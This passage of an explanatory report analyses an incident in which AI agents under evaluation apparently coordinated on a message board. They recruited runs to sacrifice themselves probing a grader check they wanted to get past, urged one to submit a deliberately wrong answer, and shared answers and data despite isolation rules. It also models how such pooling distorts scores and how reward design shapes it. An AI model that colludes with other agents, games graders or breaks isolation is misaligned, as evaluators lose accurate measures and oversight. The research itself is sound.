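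The mistake greatly changes how much a volunteer gave up. In the earlier example, a run with a 2% chance of passing gave up less than 2 percentage points by accepting a 90% risk of ruin. But if the agent would otherwise have submitted the answer it had, its chance of passing was close to 100%, and its expected loss was close to 90 points.

It might not have submitted that answer, though. An agent that thought its answer was worthless could have kept looking for a better one until its budget ran out, or until it stopped with the others on 12 July. METR did not carefully investigate what agents submitted when their time was up. Poisoned agents could have passed, and those claiming to have nothing to lose were probably wrong, but it is unknown how many would have passed.

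The recruiters chose volunteers by treating poisoned runs as expendable and clean ones as worth protecting. If METR is right about the grading, there was no such difference, because a poisoned agent already had an answer that would pass and a clean agent could have obtained one in the same way. ARVO36861B's assurance that KAM1196A would lose no scoring value was therefore false, although nothing suggests that ARVO36861B knew this. KAM1196A, EARLY[big] and the "permadeath" volunteer all agreed at least partly because of the same error.

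What an agent gave up also depended on the experiment. An agent that arranged a report and then submitted the answer it had may well have passed, and so given up only the rest of its budget. An agent that crashed before submitting also lost its chance to pass. METR describes KAM1196A's promise as being about the task environment, but part of ARVO36861B's message seems to ask for a deliberately wrong answer as the final submission. If that is what ARVO36861B meant, keeping the promise would have made KAM1196A fail a task it would probably have passed.

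The experiments could have exposed the mistake. When the successor revived the work on the grader, it hoped a volunteer could tell the board whether it had passed or failed. If a poisoned agent had submitted its answer and reported a pass, the others would have had strong evidence that the check they feared did not exist. METR describes no case of such a report.

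## When does a group gain by letting some members fail?

The July recruiters treated some runs as worth sacrificing. Whether a group passes more tasks this way depends on how much the volunteer loses, how likely its test is to help, and how many others can use the result.

### The break-even size

Suppose *N* agents are each attempting a task, and one of them can run a test that lowers its own chance of passing by *p*. This *p* is the whole expected loss, meaning the risk of ruin multiplied by the run's chance of passing. With probability *q* the test produces something useful, and each of the other *N* − 1 agents then becomes more likely to pass by *d*. On average the others gain *q*(*N* − 1)*d* passes and the volunteer loses *p*, so the group gains if

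*q*(*N* − 1)*d* > *p*, which is the same as *N* > 1 + *p*/(*qd*).

If *p* = 0.10, *q* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.04, the break-even size is 1 + 0.10/0.002, or 51 agents. All three numbers are invented, though the first two are close to the risks that agent 49903 weighed before it withdrew.

| Agents (*N*) | Others' expected gain, in passes | Volunteer's expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.078 | 0.10 | −0.022 |
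| 51 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.198 | 0.10 | +0.098 |
| 1,200 | 2.398 | 0.10 | +2.298 |

These averages depend on a few tests with large gains. With 100 agents, the test reveals nothing useful 95% of the time, and the volunteer's sacrifice helps no one. In the other 5% of cases, 99 agents each become four percentage points more likely to pass, which adds up to about four extra passes. A group that judged such tests by their usual outcome would stop running them, even though they produce a net gain on average.

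In practice, *N* is smaller than the total number of agents, because it counts only those that are still running when the result arrives, that read it, and whose tasks it bears on. The 1,200 agents on the message board were not all running at the same time. Many stopped early on 12 July, so the result of a test done late on 11 July would have been useful to them for only a few hours.

A test can also be informative when it goes wrong, as 53927's was when its silence served as a warning. So *q* is the chance of learning something useful, which may be much higher than the chance of getting the result the agents hoped for.

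### When the volunteer has little to lose

If *p* is close to zero, almost any test is worth running. With *p* = 0.001 and the other numbers unchanged, the break-even size falls to 1.5, so one other agent is enough. Even a poor test, with a 1% chance of helping each of the others by one percentage point, is worth running in any group of more than 11. This is the reason for recruiting agents that were nearly out of budget, because finding a volunteer with a low *p* is easier than inventing a better test.

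A mistake about *p* can also reverse the conclusion. If a poisoned agent estimates its expected loss at 1.8 percentage points, the test seems to break even with 10 agents. But if the agent's existing answer would pass, the loss is really about 90 points, and the group needs 451 agents to break even.

### When a second test repeats the first

If a test's outcome depends on a fixed fact about the environment, a second agent that volunteers for the same test will get the same result. The group loses *p* again and learns nothing, however many agents receive the result. This may have happened with the seven agents that went silent within five minutes on 9 July. If the experiment with the logs did stop them, the group probably learned nothing from the later runs beyond what the first loss would have taught it.

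If the outcomes are independent, a second test adds something, but less than the first, because the first may already have worked. Suppose several of the 100 agents volunteer at once, each ends its run, and one success is as useful as many. The probability that the first volunteer fails and the second succeeds is 0.05 × 0.95, and 98 agents remain to use that success, so the second volunteer adds about 0.186 passes. The twelfth adds just enough to make up for the 0.10 passes lost by ending its own run, and the thirteenth doesn't. The group does better if the volunteers go one at a time and stop after the first success, provided it can wait.

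In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) measured something similar with copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents received clues about a few simulated coin flips and estimated the probability of each outcome. Qian then calculated how much a gambler would earn by betting on those probabilities. When the clues were independent, each additional clue increased the earnings by no more than the one before, within a margin of error that Qian had fixed in advance. A second agent that saw the same flip as the first added nothing.

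There was an exception in which one agent saw a random flip and another saw only whether that flip matched the answer. Neither clue was useful alone, but together they determined the answer, and an agent that received both worked this out. A second test can therefore be worth more than the first if it supplies the missing half of an explanation. Repeating a test can also be worthwhile when the first result was ambiguous. Agent 53927 was nearly out of budget, so its silence could have had another cause, and a second silence after the same test would have made the warning more reliable.

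### Why self-interested agents test too little

The break-even condition describes the group's total result, but it doesn't give the volunteer a reason to act. Economists have studied this incentive problem since the 1990s using the "two-armed bandit", named after the slot machine, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options and learns about them only by trying them. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extended the bandit problem to many players who can watch each other. All of them can use what one player finds out, so information becomes a public good, and each player is tempted to leave the experimenting to others.

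*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) analyzes this in a simpler model. Each player divides its effort between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky option that is either good for everybody or bad for everybody. A bad one never pays, while a good one pays out at random times. The first payout anyone receives therefore shows all the players that the risky option is good. Until then, they grow steadily more pessimistic, and if no payout comes, they eventually stop trying the risky option.

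Players who want the best result for the whole group give up when the probability that the risky option is good falls to

*μs* / [(*μ* + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + *μs*],

where *s* is the safe payoff, *g* is the average payoff of a good risky option, and *μ* measures how impatient the players are relative to how often a good option pays. With the invented values *s* = 1, *g* = 2 and *μ* = 1, this is 1/(*N* + 2). A single player gives up when the probability reaches one third. Ten cooperating players continue until it is one twelfth, and a hundred until it is about 1%.

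If self-interested players all use the same strategy and none can do better by changing it, they instead stop testing at one third, whether there are two of them or a thousand. If they start from even odds and no payout comes, ten such players together do only as much testing as one player alone, while ten cooperating players would do about three and a half times as much. *Undiscounted Bandit Games (2019)* describes the same pattern, in which the number of players does not affect when they give up, as a stark sign of free-riding.

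Self-interested players test less because the benefit of each experiment is shared with the rest of the group. Close to the point where a cooperating group would stop, the player who runs one more experiment gets back only 1/*N* of what they give up to run it. They also test more slowly, because waiting is more attractive when others are testing and sharing their results.

Other assumptions soften this result. Bolton and Harris also found an "encouragement effect", in which a player may test more now so that others' tests yield useful information sooner. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) models innovators whose exploration creates public knowledge, and finds that the prospect of better innovations later can offset much of the free-riding. In the two-player model in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025), players see each other's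 choices but not the outcomes. A player who keeps testing looks as if it has succeeded, which encourages the other to test too, and the first player can then learn from the other's persistence. When neither player chooses at random, their combined testing is between one and two times the amount that is best for them jointly.

In all three models, the player that tests today is still there tomorrow to collect.

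### When the run ends before its result arrives

Keller and colleagues name two conditions for the encouragement effect. Testing now must make others more likely to test later, and their later testing must benefit the player who went first. A run that ends with its own experiment can meet the first condition but never the second. The run gains nothing from the experiment, so if *p* is above zero, purely self-interested agents would not volunteer. Raising *N*, *q* or *d* makes no difference, because all three affect only what other agents receive.

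Taking turns doesn't solve the problem either. In the model of Keller and colleagues, players who keep swapping roles can test nearly as much as is best for the group, but only if no player ever has a last turn. On its last turn, a player has no reason to test more than it would alone, and the others can foresee this. An agent that risks its own run on an experiment may well be taking its last turn.

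*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a situation closer to that of AI runs. Agents arrive one after another, and each sees the full record of earlier choices and results, makes a fixed number of choices and leaves. An agent may explore early in its stay to improve its later choices, and sometimes this exploration also teaches later agents enough to choose well. For example, if there are two options that each always give the same reward, and an agent makes two choices and keeps only the better result, the first agent tries both options and every later agent knows which is better.

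With uncertain payoffs, however, the effort typically falls short. No matter how many agents follow, there is some chance that they abandon the better option after a few unlucky results and never return to it, so the average loss grows in proportion to the number of agents. Long-lived players don't get stuck this way, because each could eventually find the better option alone.

Banihashem and colleagues give their agents a small penalty for each try, because otherwise an agent might explore even when it had little or nothing to gain. This assumption matters for the July volunteers. At exactly *p* = 0, an agent has no selfish reason to volunteer or to refuse. Agents that believed they were poisoned, or that had almost no budget left, thought they were close to this point, so a very slight reason could have been enough to make them volunteer. EARLY[big] is harder to explain this way because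 it had a very large budget left. The model also doesn't fit easily with a group in which METR noticed no free-riding.

### When pooled information misleads

The break-even condition assumes that *q* and *d* are known. In a real group, someone has to estimate them, and agents that share information may also share a bad estimate.

An information cascade occurs when agents follow earlier choices instead of their own evidence. Suppose each agent privately receives a hint that is right 70% of the time, and the agents announce their conclusions one after another. If the first two hints are both wrong, which happens 9% of the time, the third agent sensibly follows the first two even if its own hint is right, because two announcements outweigh one hint. Every later agent is in the same position, so no later announcement carries new information. If the first two agents disagree, the process starts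 over with the next two, and in the long run about 16% of groups settle on the wrong answer. If a thousand agents instead voted using only their own hints, the majority would almost never be wrong.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested how readily language models fall into this pattern. They showed the titles of 48 newly generated songs to 168,480 simulated agents built from 13 models. Each agent chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and others did not. For each model, eight separate groups saw these counts, which started at zero, and another eight also had the songs sorted by popularity.

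The counts shifted all 13 models' choices away from those they made alone. On average, the shift was about nine times as large as in an earlier experiment with people when the songs appeared in random order, and about four times as large when the most popular songs came first. For every model, the choices of the first 30 agents in the sorted lists predicted a song's later popularity better than the model's independent judgement did. People's choices drifted back towards their independent preferences in 15 of 16 groups. The models' choices did not consistently do so, though they might have in a longer experiment.

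The comparison with people is rough, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge, because the people listened to music and decided how many songs to try. Songs also have no correct answer, so the experiment shows herding rather than error. For the July group, the more worrying result is how much influence the earliest choices had. Its first agents formed their belief about the grader within hours, before most of the others arrived.

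Studies disagree on whether better models are less prone to this. Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general index of ability departed less from their independent judgement. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology (2026)* reports the reverse for agents that judge applications in sequence. Small models agreed with each other about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while large ones agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. The paper's plausible explanation is that a more capable model gives reasons that sound authoritative and are harder to dispute, though similar models may also agree because they reach the same view independently. The song experiment could not detect this effect because its agents saw only counts, whereas the July agents read each other's arguments.

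That paper also found that later agents refused 23% more applications when the data came with cautious wording, such as "slightly elevated but acceptable", than when the same data was worded neutrally. The July warning against forcing restarts also became firmer as agents passed it on, with little new evidence to support it.

Group size can matter too. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked a small language model whether it would share a political post, given how many of its contacts had done so. The model shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. If other models respond similarly, a belief held by a fifth of the agents may spread little in a small team but quickly in a large one. However, this model was instructed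 to maximise engagement, which is a different task from checking a technical claim.

Copies of an agent can make the same errors even if they never influence each other. Suppose ten agents, each right 70% of the time, give the same answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are almost 4,800 to 1. If they all make the same errors, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as for one agent. An agent reading ten confirmations from copies of itself can't easily tell which case applies.

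Estimates of *d* are especially likely to be too high. In a large group, some agents will overrate a test by chance, and those agents are the most likely to propose it and recruit for it. The recruiter also doesn't bear the loss if the estimate is wrong. If agents believe that *d* is 0.04 and it is really 0.01, the break-even size in the running example rises from 51 to 201. A group of 100 would then think it was giving up 0.10 passes to gain 0.198, when it would actually gain about 0.05.

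At *d* = 0, no group is large enough to gain by letting some members fail. This may have been true of much of the July work on the grader. If METR is right that the check the agents feared did not exist, a way past it would not have helped any agent pass.

False results can leave the group worse off. Suppose a test has a probability *f* of producing a misleading report that lowers each other agent's chance by *h*. The group gains only if (*N* − 1)(*qd* − *fh*) is greater than *p*. In the running example, with *f* = 0.02 and *h* = 0.10, the harm to the other agents exactly cancels the benefit, whatever the size of the group. If *fh* is greater than *qd*, adding agents increases the damage. The false forecast of a third wave of restarts shows how a misleading report can spread.

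A message board has one advantage over the song charts, which is that agents can post their evidence as well as their conclusions, so others can check it. The July agents corrected their first theories about the restarts this way. Sharing evidence helps only if some agent interprets it differently, which is less likely among copies.

### What happens to the scores

Pooling information harms the evaluation even when the group gains. OpenAI writes that its agents are meant to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. Without that isolation, the share of runs that pass no longer estimates how often one agent passes on its own.

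Suppose a model that would pass 20% of the time alone is run 1,000 times, which would give 200 passes. Fifty agents end their runs to inform the others, which loses 10 passes on average. Another 100 submit answers they took from other agents, and all of them pass. Twenty of those would have passed anyway, so borrowing adds 80 passes. The recorded score rises to 27%, although the model is no better at the tasks.

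The two distortions can also cancel. If 200 agents sacrifice their runs and 50 borrow answers, the group loses 40 passes and gains 40, so the score is still exactly 20%. A quarter of the runs then don't measure what the model can do alone, and readers can't tell this from the total. Comparisons between batches also become less reliable, because agents launched later have more answers to borrow and may score higher even though the model's weights haven't changed.

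Communication also makes the score less precise. When runs are independent, a thousand of them pin down a pass rate of 20% with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 1.3 percentage points. When runs share information, they tend to pass or fail together. If every pair has a correlation of *r*, then *n* runs are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For 1,000 runs and *r* = 0.01, this is about 91, and the standard error rises to about 4.2 points. A five-point difference between two models, which would be fairly convincing with independent runs, could then easily be due to chance.

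With a correlation of 0.01, learning that one run passed raises the chance that another did from 20% to 20.8%, a difference too small to notice by reading transcripts. Extra runs don't help much either, because the formula never rises above 1/*r*, which here is 100.

In July, discarding every run that used the message board, the obvious remedy, would have made the model look better than it is. Only a small share of the agents used the board, but they were mostly discussing tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved, so removing them would have left a sample with too many easy tasks.

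## How does the way reward is assigned decide whether agents learn to sacrifice?

Nobody programs a language model to be purely self-interested, which would rule out volunteering for an experiment that ends its run. Training makes each of its actions more or less likely depending on the score the training algorithm attaches to that action. Under per-run credit, the score comes only from the run in which the action took place, while group reward also counts other agents' results.

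### What a training update reinforces

A model's policy is the rule, set by its weights, that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Developers usually train language-model agents with some version of the policy gradient. After a run, the algorithm works out which small change to the weights would make the run's actions more likely, and scales that change by the reward. Averaged over many runs, the update is

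E[*R* × ∇log *π*(*a*)],

where *a* stands for the run's actions, *π*(*a*) for the probability the policy gave them, ∇log *π*(*a*) for the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest, *R* for the reward, and E for the average. Developers usually subtract a reference score, such as the average, from *R*. What remains is the advantage. If it is positive, the run's actions become more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

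Now suppose *N* copies run at the same time and the developers want the highest total score. The total is *R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ, with *n* = *N*, so the update that raises it multiplies each agent's actions by everybody's results:

sum over agents *i* of E[(*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ) × ∇log *π*(*a*ᵢ)].

Per-run credit keeps only *R*ᵢ inside the brackets. It drops the terms that pair agent *i*'s actions with another agent's score, which measure how much agent *i* helped or harmed that agent.

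If the agents are isolated, nothing agent *i* does can change another's score, so these terms average out to zero and dropping them only removes noise. Developers who believe their agents can't communicate therefore have a good reason to use per-run credit. But if the agents do communicate, the dropped terms contain the whole benefit of helping another agent.

When agents share weights, a recipient's success updates every copy, but the update reinforces what the recipient did, such as reading a message board and using what it found there. The helper's act happened in a different run, which has its own score. The update can also affect behaviour in similar situations, but nothing in the reward steers that effect towards helping.

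Inheritance works differently. If an animal saves her sister's young, they may carry the genes for helping whether or not their mother ever helped anyone. A policy gradient reinforces the actions a successful agent took, and not every disposition it happened to carry. (Selection between whole populations, which copies or discards complete agents, is closer to inheritance.)

### Five agents and one volunteer

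As an invented example, suppose five agents each have a 0.05 chance of passing. One of them can give up its own chance to learn something that raises the other four agents' chances to 0.20 each.

| | Nobody volunteers | One volunteers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's chance of passing | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Other four together | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.60 |
| Total expected passes | 0.25 | 0.80 | +0.55 |

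When each agent is credited only with its own run's reward, volunteering earns 0.05 less than carrying on, so training makes it rarer. If the algorithm credits the volunteer with the total reward, volunteering earns 0.55 more and becomes more common, even with the same agents, weights and finding.

Per-run credit still rewards the other four copies for using the finding, because each passes more often when it does. Training therefore reinforces reading and copying while discouraging the sacrifice that produced the finding. If this continues, the model becomes very good at using shared findings, but its copies no longer share any.

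Group reward has a problem of its own, because all five agents run the same policy. If that policy always volunteers, all five give up their runs and nobody passes. Suppose instead that each volunteers independently with probability *v*, and that a second volunteer adds nothing. The expected total is

(1 − *v*) − 0.75(1 − *v*)⁵,

which is highest when *v* is about 0.28. The group then expects about 0.57 passes, which is more than twice the 0.25 it gets if nobody volunteers but well short of 0.80. The shortfall comes from the times when nobody steps forward and the times when several do. To get the full 0.80, the copies need something that tells them apart, such as different budgets, and a way to agree which of them goes. So group reward can reinforce asking for volunteers and announcing one's plans as well as the sacrifice itself.

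### Mixing an agent's own reward with the team's

Developers can also choose something in between. OpenAI did so when it trained OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five characters called heroes fight each other. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning (2019)* calls the mixing weight "team spirit". If hero *i* earns *ρ*ᵢ and the team's average is *ρ̄*, the hero's reward is

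*r*ᵢ = (1 − *t*)*ρ*ᵢ + *tρ̄*.

At *t* = 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at *t* = 1 all five get the average.

In the example with one volunteer, the volunteer's own score falls by 0.05 and the team average rises by 0.55/5, or 0.11. The volunteer's reward therefore changes by −0.05(1 − *t*) + 0.11*t*, which is positive when *t* is above 0.3125. OpenAI Five's team spirit, its value of *t*, started at 0.3 and later rose to 1.0. With those settings, training would have slightly discouraged this sacrifice at first and reinforced it later.

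The comparison with Dota is loose, because a hero that dies returns to the game after a while, but a run that ends can't resume. OpenAI also gave some rewards to the whole team whatever the value of *t*. A hero lost 1 point for dying, while every hero gained 3 points when the team destroyed one of the enemy's second-tier towers. Before OpenAI's other adjustments to the rewards, then, a hero that died bringing down such a tower could gain more than it lost even with no team spirit.

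The threshold depends on the size of the group. If the volunteer loses *c* and each of the other *N* − 1 agents gains *b*, training reinforces volunteering when

*t* > *Nc* / [(*N* − 1)(*b* + *c*)].

In a large group this threshold is close to *c*/(*b* + *c*), so it depends on how one recipient's gain compares with the volunteer's loss, and adding more recipients hardly lowers it. In the earlier test, the volunteer lost 0.10 and each other agent gained 0.002 on average. With 1,200 agents the group gains about 2.3 passes, yet *t* has to be above 0.98 before training reinforces the test. This is because the average divides the benefit among 1,200 agents, while the part of the reward based on the volunteer's own score includes the full loss. A moderate team spirit can therefore produce agents that make sacrifices in a team of five but not in a much larger group, even when the larger group would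 gain more.

### Why a team's total is a noisy signal

OpenAI wanted its heroes to end up playing for the team, but it started training with team spirit below 1 to reduce noise. Under a shared reward, a hero can receive credit for something good a teammate did. OpenAI found that a lower setting made the early updates less erratic while the heroes were still learning to fight.

The noise gets much worse in large groups. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 20% chance of passing. By luck alone, their total varies with a standard deviation of about 12.6 passes per batch. If one agent's post raises ten other agents' chances by one percentage point each, it adds 0.1 passes on average. The algorithm would have to average over about 16,000 batches to reduce the noise to the size of that effect.

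*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for training teams of language models, describes free-riding as a typical failure of shared reward, because an agent that contributes almost nothing gets the same credit as the rest. This free-riding has a different cause from the kind that economists study, which arises under per-run credit because an agent does better by letting others gather the information at the expense of their own runs. Full group reward doesn't favour idleness, since the total would be higher if the agent helped, but the signal may be too weak for training to remove it.

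David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who studied large collectives of learning agents, proposed a remedy known as the difference reward. Agent *i* receives

*D*ᵢ = *G* − *G*₋ᵢ,

where *G* is the group's total and *G*₋ᵢ is what the total would have been without agent *i*. In the group of five, the other four would expect 0.20 passes if the volunteer had never existed. If it volunteers, it receives 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and if it works on its own task, 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. The gap is the same 0.55 that the group gains. This always holds, because *G*₋ᵢ doesn't depend on what agent *i* does, so an action raises the agent's difference reward exactly when it raises the total.

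Much of the noise cancels in the subtraction. In the group of 1,000, the post affected only ten agents. If the other 990 would have had the same results without it, the only noise left is the variation in those ten agents' results, about 1.3 passes. The algorithm then needs about 160 batches instead of 16,000.

It is hard to find out what would have happened without the agent. In a simple simulation, developers can run the episode again without it. With a message board, they would have to rerun every agent that read its post, and every agent that read something those agents wrote. They can estimate the answer instead, but few have tried this for individual messages. Zhang found only one work that did, a method called C3, among the 84 in his curated collection, which runs to early May 2026. He argues that crediting individual messages matters because contributions are so uneven that one critical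 message can turn a failing attempt of 1,500 steps into a success.

Difference rewards also don't add up to the group's total. In the group of five, the volunteer gets 0.60 and the others get 0.20 each. That sums to 1.40, but the group's expected total is only 0.80 passes. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do add up to the total. They average each agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled, which gives the volunteer 0.30 and each of the others 0.125. The volunteer still gets far more than the 0.05 it would get for working alone, so this rule also reinforces the sacrifice. Zhang lists SHARP, a method based on the Shapley value, as a response to free-riding.

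### When copies are graded against each other

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular policy gradient method for language models, can make helping even less attractive than ordinary per-run credit does. It compares a group of attempts at the same task with each other, whether or not they work as a team. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

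With four copies, a pass worth 1 and a failure worth 0, the advantages are:

| Copies that pass | Advantage of each copy that passes | Advantage of each copy that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none fail |

If one copy finds the answer and keeps it to itself, and the other three fail, the finder's actions get an advantage of 1.73. If it posts the answer and the other three use it, all four pass with the same score, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so developers add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning (2025)*.) Posting the answer doesn't lower the finder's score, but it removes all the reinforcement its success would have received.

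The recipients gain more than the finder loses. If the finder tells only one other copy, its advantage falls from 1.73 to 1.00, while the recipient's rises from −0.58 to +1.00. Training therefore pushes the shared policy strongly towards using other agents' answers, but more weakly towards giving answers away.

Sacrifices do even worse. If none of the four copies can pass without help, they all fail and every advantage is zero. If one of them instead ruins its run to discover something that lets the other three pass, it gets an advantage of −1.73, the lowest value possible with four copies. The more copies pass because of the sacrifice, the more strongly the update discourages it.

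This applies only when the helper and the recipient are in the same comparison set. An agent that helps another with a different task doesn't raise the average it is measured against, so its only loss is the drop in its own score from helping.

Developers can also apply GRPO to teams. They have several teams attempt a task, compare the teams' results, and give every member its team's advantage. If one team in four succeeds, each of its members gets an advantage of 1.73, including any that produced no result of their own. Scoring teams reinforces the sacrifice that GRPO punished when it scored competing copies individually.

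### How an agent's own score can reinforce helping

Agents can learn to help each other under per-run credit, because an agent that posts a finding may get something useful in return before its run ends. Suppose posting uses a little budget and lowers the agent's chance of passing by 0.001, but one post in twenty brings a reply that raises it by 0.10. On average, posting raises the agent's chance of passing by 0.004, so per-run credit reinforces it. This is mutual benefit, though someone who sees only the post might mistake it for generosity.

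OpenAI illustrates what it saw during training with a made-up message in which an agent posts its answer to one question and asks for the answer to another. It found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to collaborate in training even without its official collaboration tool, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Such a rise could occur if agents trade answers while each is rewarded only for its own run, or if they are rewarded as a group. OpenAI doesn't state whose scores reinforced the behaviour.

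Acts that help other agents can also spread without benefiting the agent that performs them, because the algorithm usually credits a run as a whole. If a successful agent happened to post its notes, the update makes posting more likely, along with everything else the agent did. Over enough runs, this shouldn't favour an act that doesn't affect the score, since the act will appear just as often in comparable runs that fail. But training uses a limited number of runs, so chance can make such an act more common. The effect may last longer if the same habit helps both the agent and others. An agent that writes everything down in a shared place may do better because it can find its notes again, and the notes may also help other agents that look there.

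None of this readily explains why an agent would ruin its own run. The agent can't receive a reply afterwards, and its actions won't be reinforced, because only the actions in successful runs are. If the experiment is only risky, some of the agents that try it will survive and pass, and training will reinforce what they did. But training will also count the runs that failed because of the experiment, and on average those failures outweigh the survivals by exactly the expected loss.

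However, that loss may be close to zero. If an agent would fail anyway and its experiment helps only agents with other tasks, it gets the same reward under per-run credit whether or not it volunteers, so training doesn't discourage volunteering. If the model already tends to volunteer, for instance because it learned from human writing that people in hopeless positions help others, that tendency will survive. Per-run credit can therefore leave a model willing to sacrifice its hopeless runs but not its promising ones, even though training never rewarded a sacrifice.

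### How developers train teams of language models

The published methods differ in which agents they train and whose results they count.

| Method | Which agents learn | What their reward depends on | Does a helper have its own score to lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | All five heroes | A mixture of own and team rewards | Yes, until team spirit reaches 1 |
| WideSeek-R1 | Leader and subagents | The team's final answer | No |
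| M-GRPO | Leader and subagents, as separate models | For a subagent, the final answer and a rating of its own work | Partly |
| PARL | Leader only | The final answer, with temporary bonuses | No, and it doesn't learn |

In the three language-model methods, a leading agent divides a task among subagents, which work on their parts and report back.

*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one small model for the leader and all the subagents, and trains it to collect information into large tables. The training compares several attempts by whole teams and gives every agent in a team the same advantage, so a subagent has no individual reward to sacrifice. If its search finds nothing but the leader still produces a good table, training reinforces the failed search along with everything else the team did.

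After training, the system scored 40.0% on a measure of how many table entries were right. The untrained model, also working as a team, scored 31.2%, and a single trained agent scored 28.1%. This shows that a team can improve when its agents share a single reward, though Xu and colleagues didn't test whether dividing the credit would have worked better. They chose a shared reward partly because they feared that agents could exploit more complicated schemes. They also averaged the updates over a team's agents so that a leader couldn't increase its influence on training by starting more subagents.

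*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, M-GRPO, in which subagents do have something of their own to lose. A subagent's reward combines a check that its output has the right format, the correctness of the leader's final answer, and a language model's rating of how well the subagent did its own part. The weights on the last two act much like team spirit. Suppose the final answer has a weight of 0.5 and the rating a weight of 0.3 (both invented). A subagent that neglects its assignment to pursue a more useful lead, and so lowers its rating by 0.4, loses 0.12 in reward. Training reinforces this choice only if the lead makes a correct final answer at least 24 percentage points more likely.

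Hong and colleagues report that M-GRPO did better than training a single agent or training only the leader while its subagents stayed fixed. For practical reasons, they process a fixed number of subagent runs per attempt, eight in their experiments. If a leader starts more than eight, they discard some at random, so even a very helpful subagent may occasionally get no credit.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI uses a method called PARL for its Kimi models. According to Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), only the leader learns. The subagents are earlier versions of the model with fixed weights, and the leader's training treats their reports like any other outside information. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares this to a football team in which only the coach trains. Kimi Team trained only the leader because it is hard to tell which agents deserve credit, since the final answer can be right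 even if some subagents worked badly, or wrong even if some worked well.

The leader's reward is

*λ*₁*r*(parallel) + *λ*₂*r*(finish) + *r*(performance).

The last term measures the final result. The *r*(parallel) term rewards the leader for using subagents, since it might otherwise do everything itself. That could lead the leader to start subagents with nothing useful to do, so *r*(finish) rewards completed subtasks. Kimi Team reduces *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result is rewarded.

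PARL therefore can't teach a subagent to sacrifice itself, but it can teach a leader to use subagents freely. Kimi Team limits how long a team may take, and counts only the slowest subagent's steps at each stage. An extra subagent that finishes sooner adds nothing to this count, even if its work is useless. By the end of training, a subagent's failure lowers the leader's reward only if it makes the final answer worse or slower.

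Teams without a leader are closer to the July message board. *DecArena (2026)* trains such teams by having the current model make eight complete team attempts at each task. It compares the rewards of these attempts and updates the model on the individual agents' decisions. If the team does well, the training can therefore reinforce a decision that didn't help the agent that made it.

Zhang counts 15 works that combine several kinds of reward and 10 that rely on a shared team reward, but warns that these figures describe only the works he selected. In every combination he found, the developers had set the weights by hand. Where a combination includes both an agent's own result and the team's, the weights also determine which sacrifices training will reinforce, even if the developers were thinking only of performance.

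Subagents in the WideSeek-R1, M-GRPO and PARL set-ups never have to choose, as the July agents did, between submitting their own answer for a grade and helping another agent that will submit a different one. A subagent under WideSeek-R1 may instead learn the more general lesson that carrying out an assignment is rewarded even when it gets nothing else from the work. Whether a model trained this way would also give up a graded run when another agent asks it to depends on how the habit generalises, which can't be predicted from the reward formula.

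OpenAI has not explained how it divides reward among its agents. It has said that it trains its frontier models to communicate through the official collaboration tool, and that a model can start a small number of subagents and delegate work to them. Zhang likewise could not tell from the public material on Codex, OpenAI's system for programming with several agents, whether OpenAI trains for coordination itself. If OpenAI credits subagents with the team's result, as WideSeek-R1 does, its models have practiced working for a score that isn't their own, whereas if it trains only the leader, as Kimi Team does, they have practiced using up other agents' runs.

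## What have evolving robots and simulated learners shown about costly sharing?

Biologists have long asked how a behaviour that harms the animal performing it could spread. William Hamilton published the best-known answer in 1964. Researchers have since tested it on simulated robots whose control programs evolve, and have tried related ideas on agents that learn from rewards.

### Hamilton's rule

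According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping when

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness.

Relatedness is a statistical measure. It compares the recipient with an average member of the population and asks how much more similar to the helper it is. For groups made up of clones and strangers, it can be written as

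*r* = (*G* − *P*) / (1 − *P*),

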